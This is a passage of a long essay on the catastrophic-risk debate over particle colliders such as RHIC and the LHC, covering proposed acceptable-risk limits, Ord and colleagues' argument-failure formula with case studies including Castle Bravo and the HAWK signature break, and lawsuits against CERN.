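Dar and his coauthors concluded from their two limits that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years, or for 5 million in the slow case. Kent told them in January 2000 that this was wrong. At a risk of 1 in 500 million per year, a machine that runs for 500 million years has a 63 percent chance of destroying the Earth. The limit shows only that a disaster would be unlikely to come early in that period. Calogero suggested saying that the time before a disaster might occur was *at least* of the order of a hundred million years, a wording he thought more correct and perhaps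 less soothing.

### How low is low enough

No one had agreed on an acceptable risk before RHIC started. Arthur Compton's figure of three in a million was his own recollection of what he would have accepted in wartime. With the world population of 1945, it comes to about 7,000 expected deaths. Several people have since proposed limits for peacetime experiments, with different numbers and different reasoning.

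Kent started from British rules on burying nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board, which then advised on radiation safety, wanted operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it fell below one in a million per year. The rule protects the small group of people most exposed to a site, and a typical accident might kill about five of them. That allows

10⁻⁶ × 5 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths per year.

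To keep expected deaths at the same level when 6 billion lives are at stake, the annual probability has to be about 8 × 10⁻¹⁶, which Kent rounded to 10⁻¹⁵. He said an acceptable bound should be well below this. His starting point of one in a million is debatable, because that was the level at which operators could stop looking for improvements. The absolute limit was 1 in 100,000, and using it would make the answer ten times less strict. That difference hardly matters here, because the upper bound on the probability derived from exploding stars is 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, about two million times Kent's figure.

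Kent's stricter limit includes future generations. He assumed that about 10 billion people could live on Earth at any time for another billion years, with lifespans of about 100 years. That makes 10¹⁷ future lives, or 10 million times the number of people alive at one time. Dividing 10⁻¹⁵ by 10 million gives 10⁻²² per year. He called the calculation crude and the principle controversial, though the radiation board also held that future people deserve at least as much protection as those alive now. He suggested that readers unsure of their own view ask whether a disaster that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed almost everyone and left the planet habitable. Anyone who says yes is giving great weight to future lives, because the number of immediate deaths is nearly the same.

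Calogero compared artificial risks with natural ones. An asteroid more than 10 kilometers across, which would probably end human life, hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. He thought any human activity should be less dangerous than that, perhaps by a factor of as much as 10,000. This gave him a limit of one in a trillion (10⁻¹²) per year, below which he would probably approve a worthwhile experiment. He meant this limit only for large projects, which are few and attract careful oversight. If 6 billion people each did something that carried a one in a trillion annual risk of ending the world, the total would be 0.6 percent a year, and humanity would probably not last many centuries.

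Decision-makers also discussed a looser version of the comparison, called the "asteroid test". Kent cites a February 2000 Brookhaven memo to Marburger as one example. As he describes the test, an experiment passes if its risk is below about one in a billion per year. He found this unconvincing because people do not normally think that an unavoidable danger entitles someone else to add to it. An industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not defend itself by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes. Asteroid impacts may also be avoidable, since engineers are working on ways to deflect asteroids.

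Posner asked how much risk of catastrophe people should accept to obtain a given benefit. The acceptable risk then depends on the benefit, so no single limit applies to every experiment. Suppose, for illustration, that a government values each life at $1 million and expects a collider to produce $100 million a year in benefits beyond its running costs. Losing 6 billion people would cost $6,000 trillion, so the collider would break even at a risk of about 1 in 60 million per year. That is more lenient than any of the fixed limits. But if the government also counts future generations, as Kent does, the break-even risk falls by a factor of 10 million, to less than 2 in a quadrillion (10¹⁵). Cost-benefit analysis makes these choices explicit, but someone still has to make them, and nobody has a good way to put a dollar value on scientific knowledge such as how quarks behave.

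| Proposed limit | Highest annual risk | Expected deaths per year among 6 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid test, as Kent describes it | 10⁻⁹ | 6 |
| Calogero | 10⁻¹² | 0.006 |
| Kent, counting people alive now | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.000006 |
| Kent, counting future generations | 10⁻²² | Less than a trillionth |

The observational bounds on strangelets at RHIC also vary widely. The strongest bound from the Moon, 2 × 10⁻¹² per year, passes the asteroid test but exceeds Calogero's limit by a factor of two and Kent's by a factor of 2,000 or more. The main bound from exploding stars narrowly fails even the asteroid test, though it would pass if the standard were simply the frequency of large impacts. Jaffe and colleagues thought that bound too cautious. If iron nuclei make strangelets nearly as well as gold, and do so at AGS energy, far more natural collisions count, and the bound falls to about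 10⁻²¹ over RHIC's lifetime. This is about 10⁻²² per year, equal to Kent's strictest limit, but it still depends on strangelets lasting long enough to end up in a star. The proposed standards differ so much that a laboratory choosing one after seeing the bounds can nearly always find one it meets, which is a strong reason to choose the standard first, as Kent recommended.

### Would strict limits stop everything?

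Kent's critics said that his limits were utopian and that applying them consistently would mean giving up much more than colliders. He answered that nobody had yet named an activity the limits would wrongly forbid, and that the policy could change if someone did. He also thought physicists could often improve a bound by trying harder. At RHIC, for example, they could have done more theoretical work and started with cautious experiments to test their understanding before running the full program.

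His strictest limit, 10⁻²² per year, can sometimes be met. For vacuum decay at RHIC, even the weaker of the two bounds, 2 × 10⁻²⁶ over ten years, is tens of thousands of times lower than that limit, provided that the argument behind it is sound. Strangelets are harder because natural collisions are a poorer comparison, so showing that they meet the limit would depend on theory.

A better objection is that Kent considered the risks of research but not its benefits. He partly agreed, since RHIC would advance basic science and there was some chance, not necessarily small compared with 10⁻¹⁵, that its results would one day help to save many lives. The results might also contribute to something harmful, but anyone who thinks science has done more good than harm can weigh the chance of saving lives against the risk. Kent insisted that this was different from the argument physicists had made, because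 benefits can justify a risk without making it negligible. Brookhaven had never told the public that RHIC was worth a small chance of destroying the Earth.

Another reply was that people happily take risks for a better life, and that a whole species might reasonably do the same. Kent granted that this was arguable, but said that public policy counts lives because people agree more about the value of lives than about most other things. He could have added that mountaineers choose their own risk, whereas almost nobody on the planet had chosen the risk from RHIC.

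### Who gets to decide

Kent objected to letting a laboratory's chosen reviewers set the limit because excellent physicists may have unusual views about risk, or may never have thought about it carefully, as the "comfortable margin" suggests. He wanted the policy to reflect what most people believe after a proper debate. He did not expect everyone to agree on one number, but he hoped that a range of carefully argued opinions would at least be published.

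Calogero worried about who counted as "most people". American taxpayers paid for RHIC, so American institutions had the authority to stop it, but the rest of the world shared the danger and had no say. CERN straddles the French-Swiss border, and he understood that the French government would have the last word if a dispute went beyond the laboratory. Someone had told him that this arrangement was meant to avoid a Swiss referendum, though he did not know if that was true. He was uneasy about the French record. President Mitterrand had created an independent committee on major risks, but the government abolished it with one line in a budget bill soon after it looked into plans for a high-speed railway line near a nuclear power station.

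Even so, Calogero preferred that CERN decide for itself. He doubted that most citizens could follow an argument about very small probabilities, and he wanted scientists to have the main influence on such decisions, as long as they were candid. Kent trusted them less on this question, and the RHIC episode mostly supports him. Physicists are the right people to estimate how likely a strangelet is, but their training does not qualify them to judge whether a one in a trillion chance of killing everyone is worth taking. In 1999, seven of them misread what their own bounds implied. The people who bear the risk have the best claim to set the limit, but no institution represents all of them, so in practice governments would have to do it, preferably together.

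Posner proposed that Congress create a federal board to review projects in fields such as high-energy physics and forbid any that posed an "undue risk to human survival". As Kapusta quotes it, the proposal does not define "undue" with a number. Congress did not create the board, and no government or laboratory seems to have adopted a numerical limit for this kind of risk since. Johnson found in 2016 that American law still left federal agencies to judge whether the dangers of their own experiments were acceptable. CERN's reviewers gave their verdict on the LHC in words, as Brookhaven's had, and did not say how large a risk would have changed it.

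## Allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong

The annual risk limits proposed for RHIC went as low as 10⁻²². A physicist who calculates a risk that small has to be right about the theory, the data and the arithmetic, and nobody is right that reliably. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord and colleagues worked out how much the chance of error matters.

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its authors have estimated the chance of catastrophe on the condition that their argument is sound. The overall chance also includes argument failure, the case in which the theory, the model or a calculation is wrong:

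P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound, and the vertical bar means "given that". Ord and his coauthors supposed that the report looked solid, so that its argument had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. They also supposed that a catastrophe was unlikely even then, and gave it another 1 in 1,000. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

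or just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the report's authors improved their own number to one in a trillion, the total would hardly move. It would hardly move even if they declared the catastrophe impossible, as John Marburger did when he said there was "no chance" of disaster at RHIC, because that only sets P(X|A) to zero.

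The correction matters only for small risks with very high stakes. It might turn a 10 percent risk into 10.001 percent, a negligible change. An extra one in a million chance of harm is worth studying if the harm is a billion deaths, but not if it is a house fire.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg then applied the formula to the LHC. Suppose that people would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the machine. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the probability of disaster has to be below

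1,000 ÷ (6.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷

and the second term has to fit under that ceiling even if the first is zero. They generously assumed that only one in 10,000 arguments as good as CERN's contained a serious error. P(X|not A) would then have to be below 0.15 percent. With the more usual 1 in 1,000, it would have to be below 0.015 percent. And 1,000 deaths is a lenient limit. With the ten that Adrian Kent thought people might accept, even the generous assumption requires P(X|not A) to be below 0.0015 percent.

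They called these numbers illustrative. They concluded that nobody had justified such a low value for P(X|not A), so CERN's 2008 report should not be the final word, but they did not claim that the LHC was dangerous. They wanted a group with expertise beyond theoretical physics to work on the missing quantities.

### Theory, model and calculation

To make P(A) easier to judge, they divided an argument into three parts. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer starts with a theory, such as Newton's account of gravity. She builds a model by deciding which bodies to include and how precisely she knows their positions and speeds. Then she calculates. The theory and model need only be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question. Newton's theory is strictly wrong, but it will do for most asteroids. The chance that the whole argument is sound is

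P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

where T and M mean that the theory and the model are adequate and C that the calculations are correct. The model's chances depend on the theory, whereas a slip in arithmetic is about as likely either way.

Their example of a failed theory is Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, when it is actually about 4.5 billion. Kelvin based his estimate on the rate at which the planet loses heat, and he could not have known that radioactivity produces more heat inside it. But in 1895, the year before radioactivity was discovered, his former assistant John Perry argued that the planet could be billions of years old if heat moved through its interior more easily than Kelvin assumed. Geophysicists now think Perry had found the larger error. If so, Kelvin's main mistake was in his model, and a colleague found it using the physics of the day.

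As an example of a calculation error, "Probing the Improbable" cites the spacecraft that NASA lost at Mars in 1999. Software from the contractor Lockheed Martin used imperial units, and the NASA software that received its output expected metric ones. Other mistakes stay hidden until conditions become extreme. A search routine in Java's standard library had a bug that went unnoticed for nine years because it caused trouble only with very long lists.

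### What went wrong at Castle Bravo

An example of a failed model is the one used to predict the yield of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll on March 1, 1954. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons and the actual yield as 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

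The usual explanation is that the fuel contained two kinds of lithium and the designers expected only one, lithium-6, to react, but Bates and Chadwick (2024) say in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* that this is false. Ord and his coauthors gave the usual explanation, as did the nuclear historian Wellerstein (2014) in *Castle Bravo at 60*, and Johnson took it from Ord and his coauthors. Bates and Chadwick recalculated the explosion at Los Alamos with modern computer codes and found that lithium-7 had not added much to the yield. Surprised, they asked colleagues at Livermore, the other American bomb laboratory, to check independently, and Livermore's codes gave similar results.

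The old explanation for Bravo was easy to believe because physicists really had underestimated how readily lithium-7 produces tritium, a fusion fuel. Between March and July of 1954, they raised their estimate more than sixfold. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other deficiency, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme heat and pressure, and think the real reason may never be fully understood. Bravo was probably still a model failure, but experts were wrong for decades about which part of the model had failed.

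The size of the explosion was also less of a surprise than people say. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) found in *Castle Bravo*, a history for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, that the designers had calculated an upper limit of about 15 megatons and sent it to the leaders of the test eleven days beforehand. The task force used the most probable yield when protecting equipment and the maximum when protecting people. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, allowed for argument failure more than fifty years before anyone published the formula. In December 1953 he had ordered safety distances for aircraft that assumed his own limit, above 15 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have prevented deaths in the explosion itself.

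His caution did not protect the islanders. Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that fallout would have reached the inhabited atolls even at the expected yield. Planners had marked out a danger sector that began 15 miles wide and could not include inhabited islands. When a 7-megaton device exploded at Bikini later that spring, its cloud was 45 miles across within ten minutes. The planners had included a safety margin for the yield, but the error that harmed about 665 islanders was in the fallout forecast.

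### How often arguments fail

To estimate P(not A) roughly, Ord and colleagues started with retractions. In a large database of biomedical papers, journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000. The researchers who counted them estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Ord and colleagues treated this range as a minimum for the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted.

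"Probing the Improbable", by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, uses dosing errors in hospitals to estimate how often people make mistakes in arithmetic. Across several studies, staff gave the wrong dose in about 1 to 2 percent of cases, even though such mistakes can kill. People who assess catastrophic risks are probably more careful and have more time, but the three thought it unlikely that they were many orders of magnitude better, and considered 1 error in 1,000 simple calculations a reasonable estimate.

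Small error rates add up in a long argument. They counted about 30 steps in the limit that Dar and colleagues had derived from exploding stars. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a calculation or modeling error, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9999³⁰ ≈ 0.3 percent

which is more than a million times the risk of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year that the argument arrives at. The comparison sounds worse than it is, because most errors would not mean that RHIC was dangerous.

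These rates apply only loosely to physics reviews. A nurse calculates a dose once, in a hurry, and nobody publishes the result for critics to examine. JP, a commenter on Schneier's blog, pointed out that the estimated error rate was for arguments that nobody had scrutinized, whereas the LHC safety papers had already received a great deal of scrutiny. Many errors are also harmless. The bound of 2 × 10⁻²⁶ for vacuum decay at RHIC could be wrong by a factor of a billion and still be reassuring.

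The collider reviews are a better guide to how often such arguments are flawed, and the rate is much higher than 1 in 1,000. Physicists made only a handful of main arguments about RHIC in 1999, and critics found a flaw in most of them. No one noticed the neglect of observer selection effects until the machine had been running for five years. Each time, though, a repaired or replacement argument still indicated that the collider was safe. This suggests that P(not A) is high and P(X|not A) is low, but there are too few cases to show that P(X|not A) is as low as 1 in 1,000.

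A similar lapse occurred in ordinary engineering at the LHC. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, one of the LHC's magnet units exploded during a test in 2007 because of a design defect that four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002 had missed. The director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that built the magnet, said his staff were "dumbfounded" to have missed "some very simple balance of forces".

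### A code that survived two years of review

Cryptographers test their arguments harder than most scientists do, because attacking each other's designs is a normal part of the job. HAWK was a method for signing digital messages that its designers hoped would resist quantum computers. The US standards agency, NIST, was considering it as a future standard, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. For the smallest version of HAWK, the effort needed to recover a key fell from about 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, and the researcher who guided the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. The Hacker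 News (2026) reported that the designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK the next day.

The attack on HAWK that the reviewers missed used well-known tools and needed no fundamentally new mathematics, according to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). HAWK hides a regular grid of points in a space of many dimensions, and the attack exploits a symmetry of that grid. Earlier researchers had proved that finding such a symmetry efficiently would make an attack possible, but they had not settled whether anyone could find one in HAWK. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and a human reached similar results later the same week. Even the first AI agent to examine the key idea rejected it as infeasible, before a second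 made it work.

One failure is not enough to estimate a failure rate, and HAWK may not be typical. Ducas says his team knowingly took a risk by pushing the design toward maximum efficiency, and Anthropic did not break the full version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. A better estimate would count every design that entered the competition. Bernstein's *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* does this for an earlier NIST contest, comparing the known failure rates of all the entries, those that nobody broke in the first round, and those that NIST chose for the second. Nobody has a comparable list of catastrophe arguments. Still, HAWK makes it hard to believe that expert review reduces the chance of a serious flaw to anything like one in a million.

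### The missing number

One of Schneier's readers, Randall, imagined publishing a paper to show that a pink unicorn would not impale him. Even if 1 in 10,000 papers is wrong, he does not have a 1 in 10,000 chance of impalement, because a flaw in his paper would not make unicorns exist. This is consistent with the formula, which multiplies the chance of a flaw by P(X|not A), which is almost zero in his example. The example also shows how much the result depends on P(X|not A), which JP thought was nearly impossible to determine. Another reader, Carlo Graziani, compared the method to the Drake equation, which multiplies a string of guesses to estimate the number of alien civilizations.

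Ord and colleagues admitted that people have "very little idea" what value to use for P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is wrong. Two people can therefore use the formula correctly and get very different results. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, setting P(X|not A) at 1 in 10 gives a second term of 1 in 10,000, while setting it at 1 in a billion gives 1 in a trillion.

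People have to estimate P(X|not A) from whatever else they know besides the failed argument. This is easy for a lottery. A woman who buys a ticket may well have a 1 in 1,000 chance of having misunderstood the rules, but misunderstanding them doesn't make her ticket more likely to win. It is harder for strangelets. If the limit from exploding stars fails, physicists still have theoretical reasons to doubt that a dangerous strangelet could exist, so P(X|not A) is low to the extent that those reasons are good. But they form another argument, which could also fail. A third reader of Schneier's blog, corvi42, in effect suggested working through the alternative theories, because a flaw in one theory matters little if every reasonable alternative also gives a tiny probability.

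Rowe and Beard (2018) warn in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* that quantifying such uncertainties can easily lead to overconfidence, and that a wrong figure may do more harm than none. They add that a rough ranking of risks is often enough for setting priorities. The formula is therefore safest when used as Ord and his coauthors used it for the LHC. They calculated how low P(X|not A) would have to be, then asked whether anyone could defend that value. The formula is much less trustworthy for producing a risk estimate.

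### Doubting the warning too

Extra uncertainty could lower most risk estimates as easily as raise them. But when a report's estimate is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher, so doubt about the report raises the overall estimate. Doubt lowers very high estimates for the same reason, so this reasoning also applies to the person making the catastrophe claim.

Suppose a critic's argument, if sound, gives a new machine a 50 percent chance of destroying the Earth. Readers think the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sound, and would otherwise put the risk at one in a million. The total is

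0.5 × 0.001 + 10⁻⁶ × 0.999 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁴

or 1 in 2,000. The claim has lost nearly all its force and is still alarming. Now suppose that a specialist finds an error in it, as Giddings and Mangano did in Rainer Plaga's scenario, and readers lower its chance of being sound to one in a million. The total falls to about 1.5 in a million, most of which was there before the critic spoke. General skepticism about outsiders can't do this. Someone has to read the argument and find the mistake.

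Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg applied the test to their own paper. If there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and readers should take safety reports at face value, the example from the start of their paper becomes

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

which is still a hundred times the reported risk. This is a fair reply to someone who doubts the method. It is weaker against someone who accepts the method and doubts the inputs, because the 10⁻⁶ came from two invented figures of 1 in 1,000.

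### Whether it proves too much

Their answer to the pencil objection covers only actions with no plausible mechanism for disaster, so it does not apply to an experiment for which someone has described one. Even if the safety argument for such an experiment had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X|not A) would have to be below 10⁻¹¹ to meet Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵ per year. Any argument for so low a value could itself be wrong and would need another argument to support it, so no one could be sure that a new experiment with a described mechanism met the limit.

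Philosophers call a related problem "Pascal's mugging". A stranger threatens enormous harm unless his victim pays him, and the victim, who cannot quite rule out the threat, multiplies its tiny probability by the huge stakes and pays. *Big Bang, Low Bar (2023)* argues that very bad outcomes deserve attention even at low probabilities, and considers whether this principle would prohibit almost anything by the same reasoning. It replies that the problem hardly arises for AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny, but this reply does not help with colliders, where the claimed probabilities are minute.

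The objection limits what the formula can do. An institution that requires the total to be below 10⁻¹⁵ will either ban every experiment for which anyone has described a mechanism or invent a value of P(X|not A) that lets the experiment through. A more workable rule would set one limit for the calculated risk and a separate standard for checking the argument, such as how many people must reproduce it and how many independent lines of evidence it needs. Researchers could meet such a standard, and others could check whether they had.

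### Repeating the work and testing it on small accidents

Ord and colleagues considered independent replication the most effective remedy for many of these errors. In the check on Castle Bravo, for example, Los Alamos and Livermore used their own codes, so they would probably not have made the same programming mistake. But two groups that use the same physics will share any error in it. Replication also works only if someone does it, and nobody corrected Kent's wrong figure for RHIC until Eric Johnson tried to derive it.

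A second remedy is to test the argument on smaller events. A model that predicts rare large disasters often also predicts more frequent small ones, which people can count. Rowe and Beard give the example of Parkfield, California, which had six earthquakes between 1857 and 1966, about 22 years apart. The pattern led to a prediction that the next would come in 1988, but it came in 2004, so nobody should have trusted that model to predict something larger.

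Such tests need enough data. If a disaster has a 0.4 percent chance of happening each year, there is a 67 percent chance that a century will pass without one. Analysts can add near misses to the record, but they then have to decide what counts as one. There are few near misses to count for the collider dangers, since vacuum decay has no minor version. The search for harmless strangelets at RHIC was about as close as physicists could get to a small-scale test.

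### Computer-checked proofs

Someone can write an argument in a formal language, such as Lean, and have a program verify that every step follows from the ones before. This nearly eliminates calculation errors. It would be especially useful for arguments about catastrophes, because nobody can test them by experiment. Anthropic's researchers could confirm the HAWK attack by using it to recover keys. A second attack, on a weakened form of AES, needed far more computation than any computer could carry out, so two people spent nearly a month convincing themselves that the method was correct.

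But the program checks only the statement it receives. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* cautions that such proofs depend heavily on the theorem's formulation, which often takes a human expert to judge. In a safety argument, the statement would include assumptions about nature. Lean could confirm that the Moon's survival implies a certain limit if strangelets made there stop without breaking apart, but it could not confirm that they actually stop that way.

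Suppose an argument has a 0.1 percent chance of failing in its theory, 0.5 percent in its model and 0.3 percent in its calculations, for a total of about 0.9 percent. A perfect proof checker would eliminate the calculation errors, leaving 0.6 percent. Among the flaws in the 1999 RHIC review, it would have caught the collision rate that did not match its own total. It might have exposed the misreading of the limits by forcing the authors to state their claims exactly. It would have missed the loophole for short-lived strangelets, the extra dimensions and the selection effect.

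### Adding a second argument

If two arguments for safety are independent, both have to fail before the danger is real. Separate arguments usually share some assumptions, however, and that limits how much a second one helps. Suppose that each argument has a 1 in 100 chance of a flaw of its own, and that there is also a 1 in 500 chance of a common flaw that would defeat every argument at once. One argument alone then fails with probability

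1 − 0.998 × 0.99 ≈ 1.2 percent

and two fail together with probability

0.002 + 0.998 × 0.01² ≈ 0.21 percent

The last column of the table assumes that a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if all the arguments fail.

| Safety arguments | Chance that all fail | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.2 percent | 12 in a million |
| Two, with a possible common flaw | 0.21 percent | 2.1 in a million |
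| Three, with the same possible common flaw | 0.20 percent | 2.0 in a million |
| Two, each as reliable as the first but fully independent | 0.014 percent | 0.14 in a million |

The second argument cuts the risk by a factor of almost six. It would have cut it by a factor of more than eighty if the arguments had been fully independent. The real improvement may be even smaller than six, because if several good arguments have all failed, physicists understand the world badly, and the chance of disaster in that case could be well above 1 in 1,000.

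Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg thought that replication, separate arguments and red teams could often make errors less likely by several orders of magnitude. They praised the layered argument about black holes at the LHC for this reason. Several orders of magnitude seems optimistic when the arguments come from people with the same training. Rowe and Beard note that experts often share biases, so their agreement can create the illusion that a belief is free of bias. In the table, the third argument removes less than a twentieth of the remaining risk, so a laboratory that already had two arguments would do better to pay someone to look for the assumption they share.

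## When critics turn to courts and regulators

People who thought the collider reviews inadequate had no regulator to complain to, so some of them sued. Walter Wagner, who had asked *Scientific American* about black holes, went to court in 1999 and 2000 to stop RHIC. The *New York Times* later reported that a court dismissed his suit in 2001, by which time the collider was running. The LHC attracted more suits:

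| Court | Date of ruling | What the plaintiff wanted | Why the case failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich district court | 2008 | An order against CERN | CERN has immunity |
| European Court of Human Rights | August 2008 | Emergency measures to halt the LHC | The court gave no reasons |
| US District Court, Hawaii | September 2008 | A halt until the US government studied the dangers | No jurisdiction |
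| German Constitutional Court | February 2010 | An order that Germany press CERN to limit the energy | The plaintiff had not shown a coherent danger |
| US Court of Appeals, Ninth Circuit | August 2010 | Reversal of the Hawaii ruling | No standing to sue |
| Higher Administrative Court, Münster | October 2012 | German action against the experiments | No evidence against CERN's safety reports |

Only the Münster court ruled that the LHC was safe, and it did so by accepting CERN's reports.

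### The Hawaii suit

Wagner and Luis Sancho sued CERN and several US agencies on March 21, 2008, without a lawyer. Conflict of Laws' *Jurisdiction to Prevent the End of the World* describes them as a retired radiation safety officer and a Spanish science writer. They warned of strangelets, black holes and magnetic monopoles. Their case depended on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of any "major Federal action" before taking it. Even a win under this law would only have paused the project during the study.

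On September 26, 2008, sixteen days after the Large Hadron Collider's first beam, Chief Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii ruled in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al.* that she had no jurisdiction. She found that U.S. agencies had paid $531 million of the collider's $5.84 billion cost, or about 9 percent, and had helped build 38 of its roughly 1,890 superconducting magnets. The United States could attend meetings of CERN's Council but had no vote. Other courts had already held that a 10 percent federal share was too small to make a project a major federal action, and Gillmor concluded that the U.S. role in the collider was also too small.

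Without ridiculing the claim, she wrote that the "extremely complex debate is of concern to more than just the physicists", but that Congress had not passed the act to let people argue it out in federal court. She thought it belonged in the political process. She had also read a brief from three physicists, including Frank Wilczek, one of the RHIC reviewers. According to the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), which filed a second brief for physicists on the appeal, the physicists believed that the plaintiffs had wrongly presented the first brief as support for the lawsuit.

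On August 24, 2010, in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al*, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on a different ground, standing. A plaintiff has standing only if he faces a credible threat of injury, the defendant's conduct is the cause, and a ruling in his favor would help. The judges thought Wagner met none of these conditions, because his fear was speculative, CERN rather than the US government controlled the collider, and an American environmental study would not stop the collider. CERN was not a party to the case because nobody had properly served it with the papers. Calling the fear speculative comes close to a judgment about the physics, but the judges did not discuss any of the safety arguments.

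### CERN's immunity

CERN belongs to its member states, of which there were twenty in 2008. Its treaties with Switzerland and France protect it from legal process in both countries, and the authorities cannot enter its grounds or seize its documents without its consent. A 2004 agreement gives its official activities immunity in its members' courts. This immunity keeps one country's judges from taking control of an organization that many countries own, but it also leaves worried neighbors with nobody to sue. A German woman living in Zurich tried to sue CERN in 2008, and the Swiss court dismissed her case because of the immunity.

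In exchange, CERN has to offer a way to settle disputes, and its treaty with France provides for arbitration. As of 2009, Johnson could find no critic who had asked for it. He thought a request might be pointless because CERN would control the procedure. One critic asked the European Court of Human Rights for emergency measures in a case against Austria, and the court refused in a short email.

CERN's immunity does not extend to American courts. Johnson argued that a plaintiff could have sued CERN in Illinois, where Fermilab was due to handle about an eighth of the LHC's data. The plaintiff could have relied on the general power of courts to stop dangerous conduct rather than on environmental law. In a 1946 case, a railroad sued a coal company whose mining threatened to send part of a Kentucky mountainside onto the tracks. The appeals judges accepted that a landslide would probably not hit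 a train, but they overturned a lower court's refusal to intervene, writing that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, that standard would also shut down the railroad, because running trains always carries some risk to life. An American judge would also have had trouble enforcing an order against a machine near Geneva.

### The German complaint

After losing in Switzerland, the woman from Zurich sued her own government, Germany's, to make it use its CERN membership to keep the LHC at energies older accelerators had already reached. Courts in Cologne and Münster refused her an emergency order in 2008, so she went to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, the BVerfG (2010).

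The constitutional judges turned her down on February 18, 2010, but they set out a demanding standard. The greater the possible harm, the less likely it has to be before the state must act. When research might cause an apocalyptic disaster, current science must rule that out for practical purposes. The government also has to use the available sources of knowledge and get an expert assessment of the risk. It doesn't have to disprove every warning by experiment, because some uncertainty always remains and such a rule would make large experiments in basic physics nearly impossible. Judges can check whether the government assessed the risk responsibly, but they cannot settle a scientific controversy themselves.

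*German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) reported that a German woman's legal complaint against a particle collider failed because she could not explain coherently how it would cause the disaster she feared. The judges added that even the few scientists who thought a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had refuted their models, which depended on many uncertain assumptions.

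The Münster court rejected her appeal in the main case in October 2012. Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* reports that the court considered a danger impossible given CERN's 2003 and 2008 safety reports. Vice's *CERN Is Not Creating World-Destroying Black Holes, Court Rules* quotes its finding that there was "no evidence to doubt the correctness" of the reports. The ruling addressed safety but gave critics little that was new. They had objected to CERN's influence over those reports, and by 2008 CERN itself no longer considered its main black hole argument from 2003 sufficient on its own.

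### Judging physicists without judging the physics

Johnson wanted courts to go further. An American judge can order a halt to an activity until trial if the plaintiff raises "serious questions" and would suffer far more without the order than the defendant would with it. Losing the Earth is worse than delaying any experiment, so the decision would depend on whether the questions were serious. The hearing might be only ten days after the defendant receives notice. No judge could master the paper by Giddings and Mangano in that time, and expert witnesses would contradict each other. Johnson also thought nearly every expert would have a stake in the case, because they would fear for either their careers or their lives.

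He therefore suggested that judges estimate how likely the scientists were to be wrong, by looking at things that a non-physicist can understand:

- **The theory's foundations.** How long has the theory behind the safety argument lasted, and are scientists still arguing about it?
- **The quality of the work.** How complicated is the argument, how many assumptions does it need, and how good are the data?
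- **Neglect or credulity.** Do people in the institution feel free to voice doubts, or do they mostly hear from others who agree with them?
- **Bias.** Who benefits from a finding that the experiment is safe, and what could happen to a scientist who disagreed?

A judge could investigate these questions by ordering the laboratory to produce documents and by having physicists testify under oath.

In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, Johnson added a test of consistency. The particle physicist Lisa Randall called the risk of dangerous black holes at the LHC "essentially nonexistent", but when she wrote about the financial crisis, she warned that experts can be shortsighted and have conflicts of interest. She noticed the tension and said she did not quite know how to resolve it. This is the weakest of Johnson's tests, since someone can reasonably trust physicists more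 than bankers.

### What a judge would have found at CERN

Johnson applied his tests to the LHC. In assessing the theory's foundations, he noted that physicists had changed their main argument about black holes twice in nine years, and that John Ellis of CERN called the subject "fast moving". He concluded that the 2008 argument was too new to rely on. That seems unfair to CERN, because the fast-moving part was the theory that the LHC could make black holes at all. The argument from white dwarfs assumes that this theory is right and then relies on cosmic rays and old stars, which physicists understand much better.

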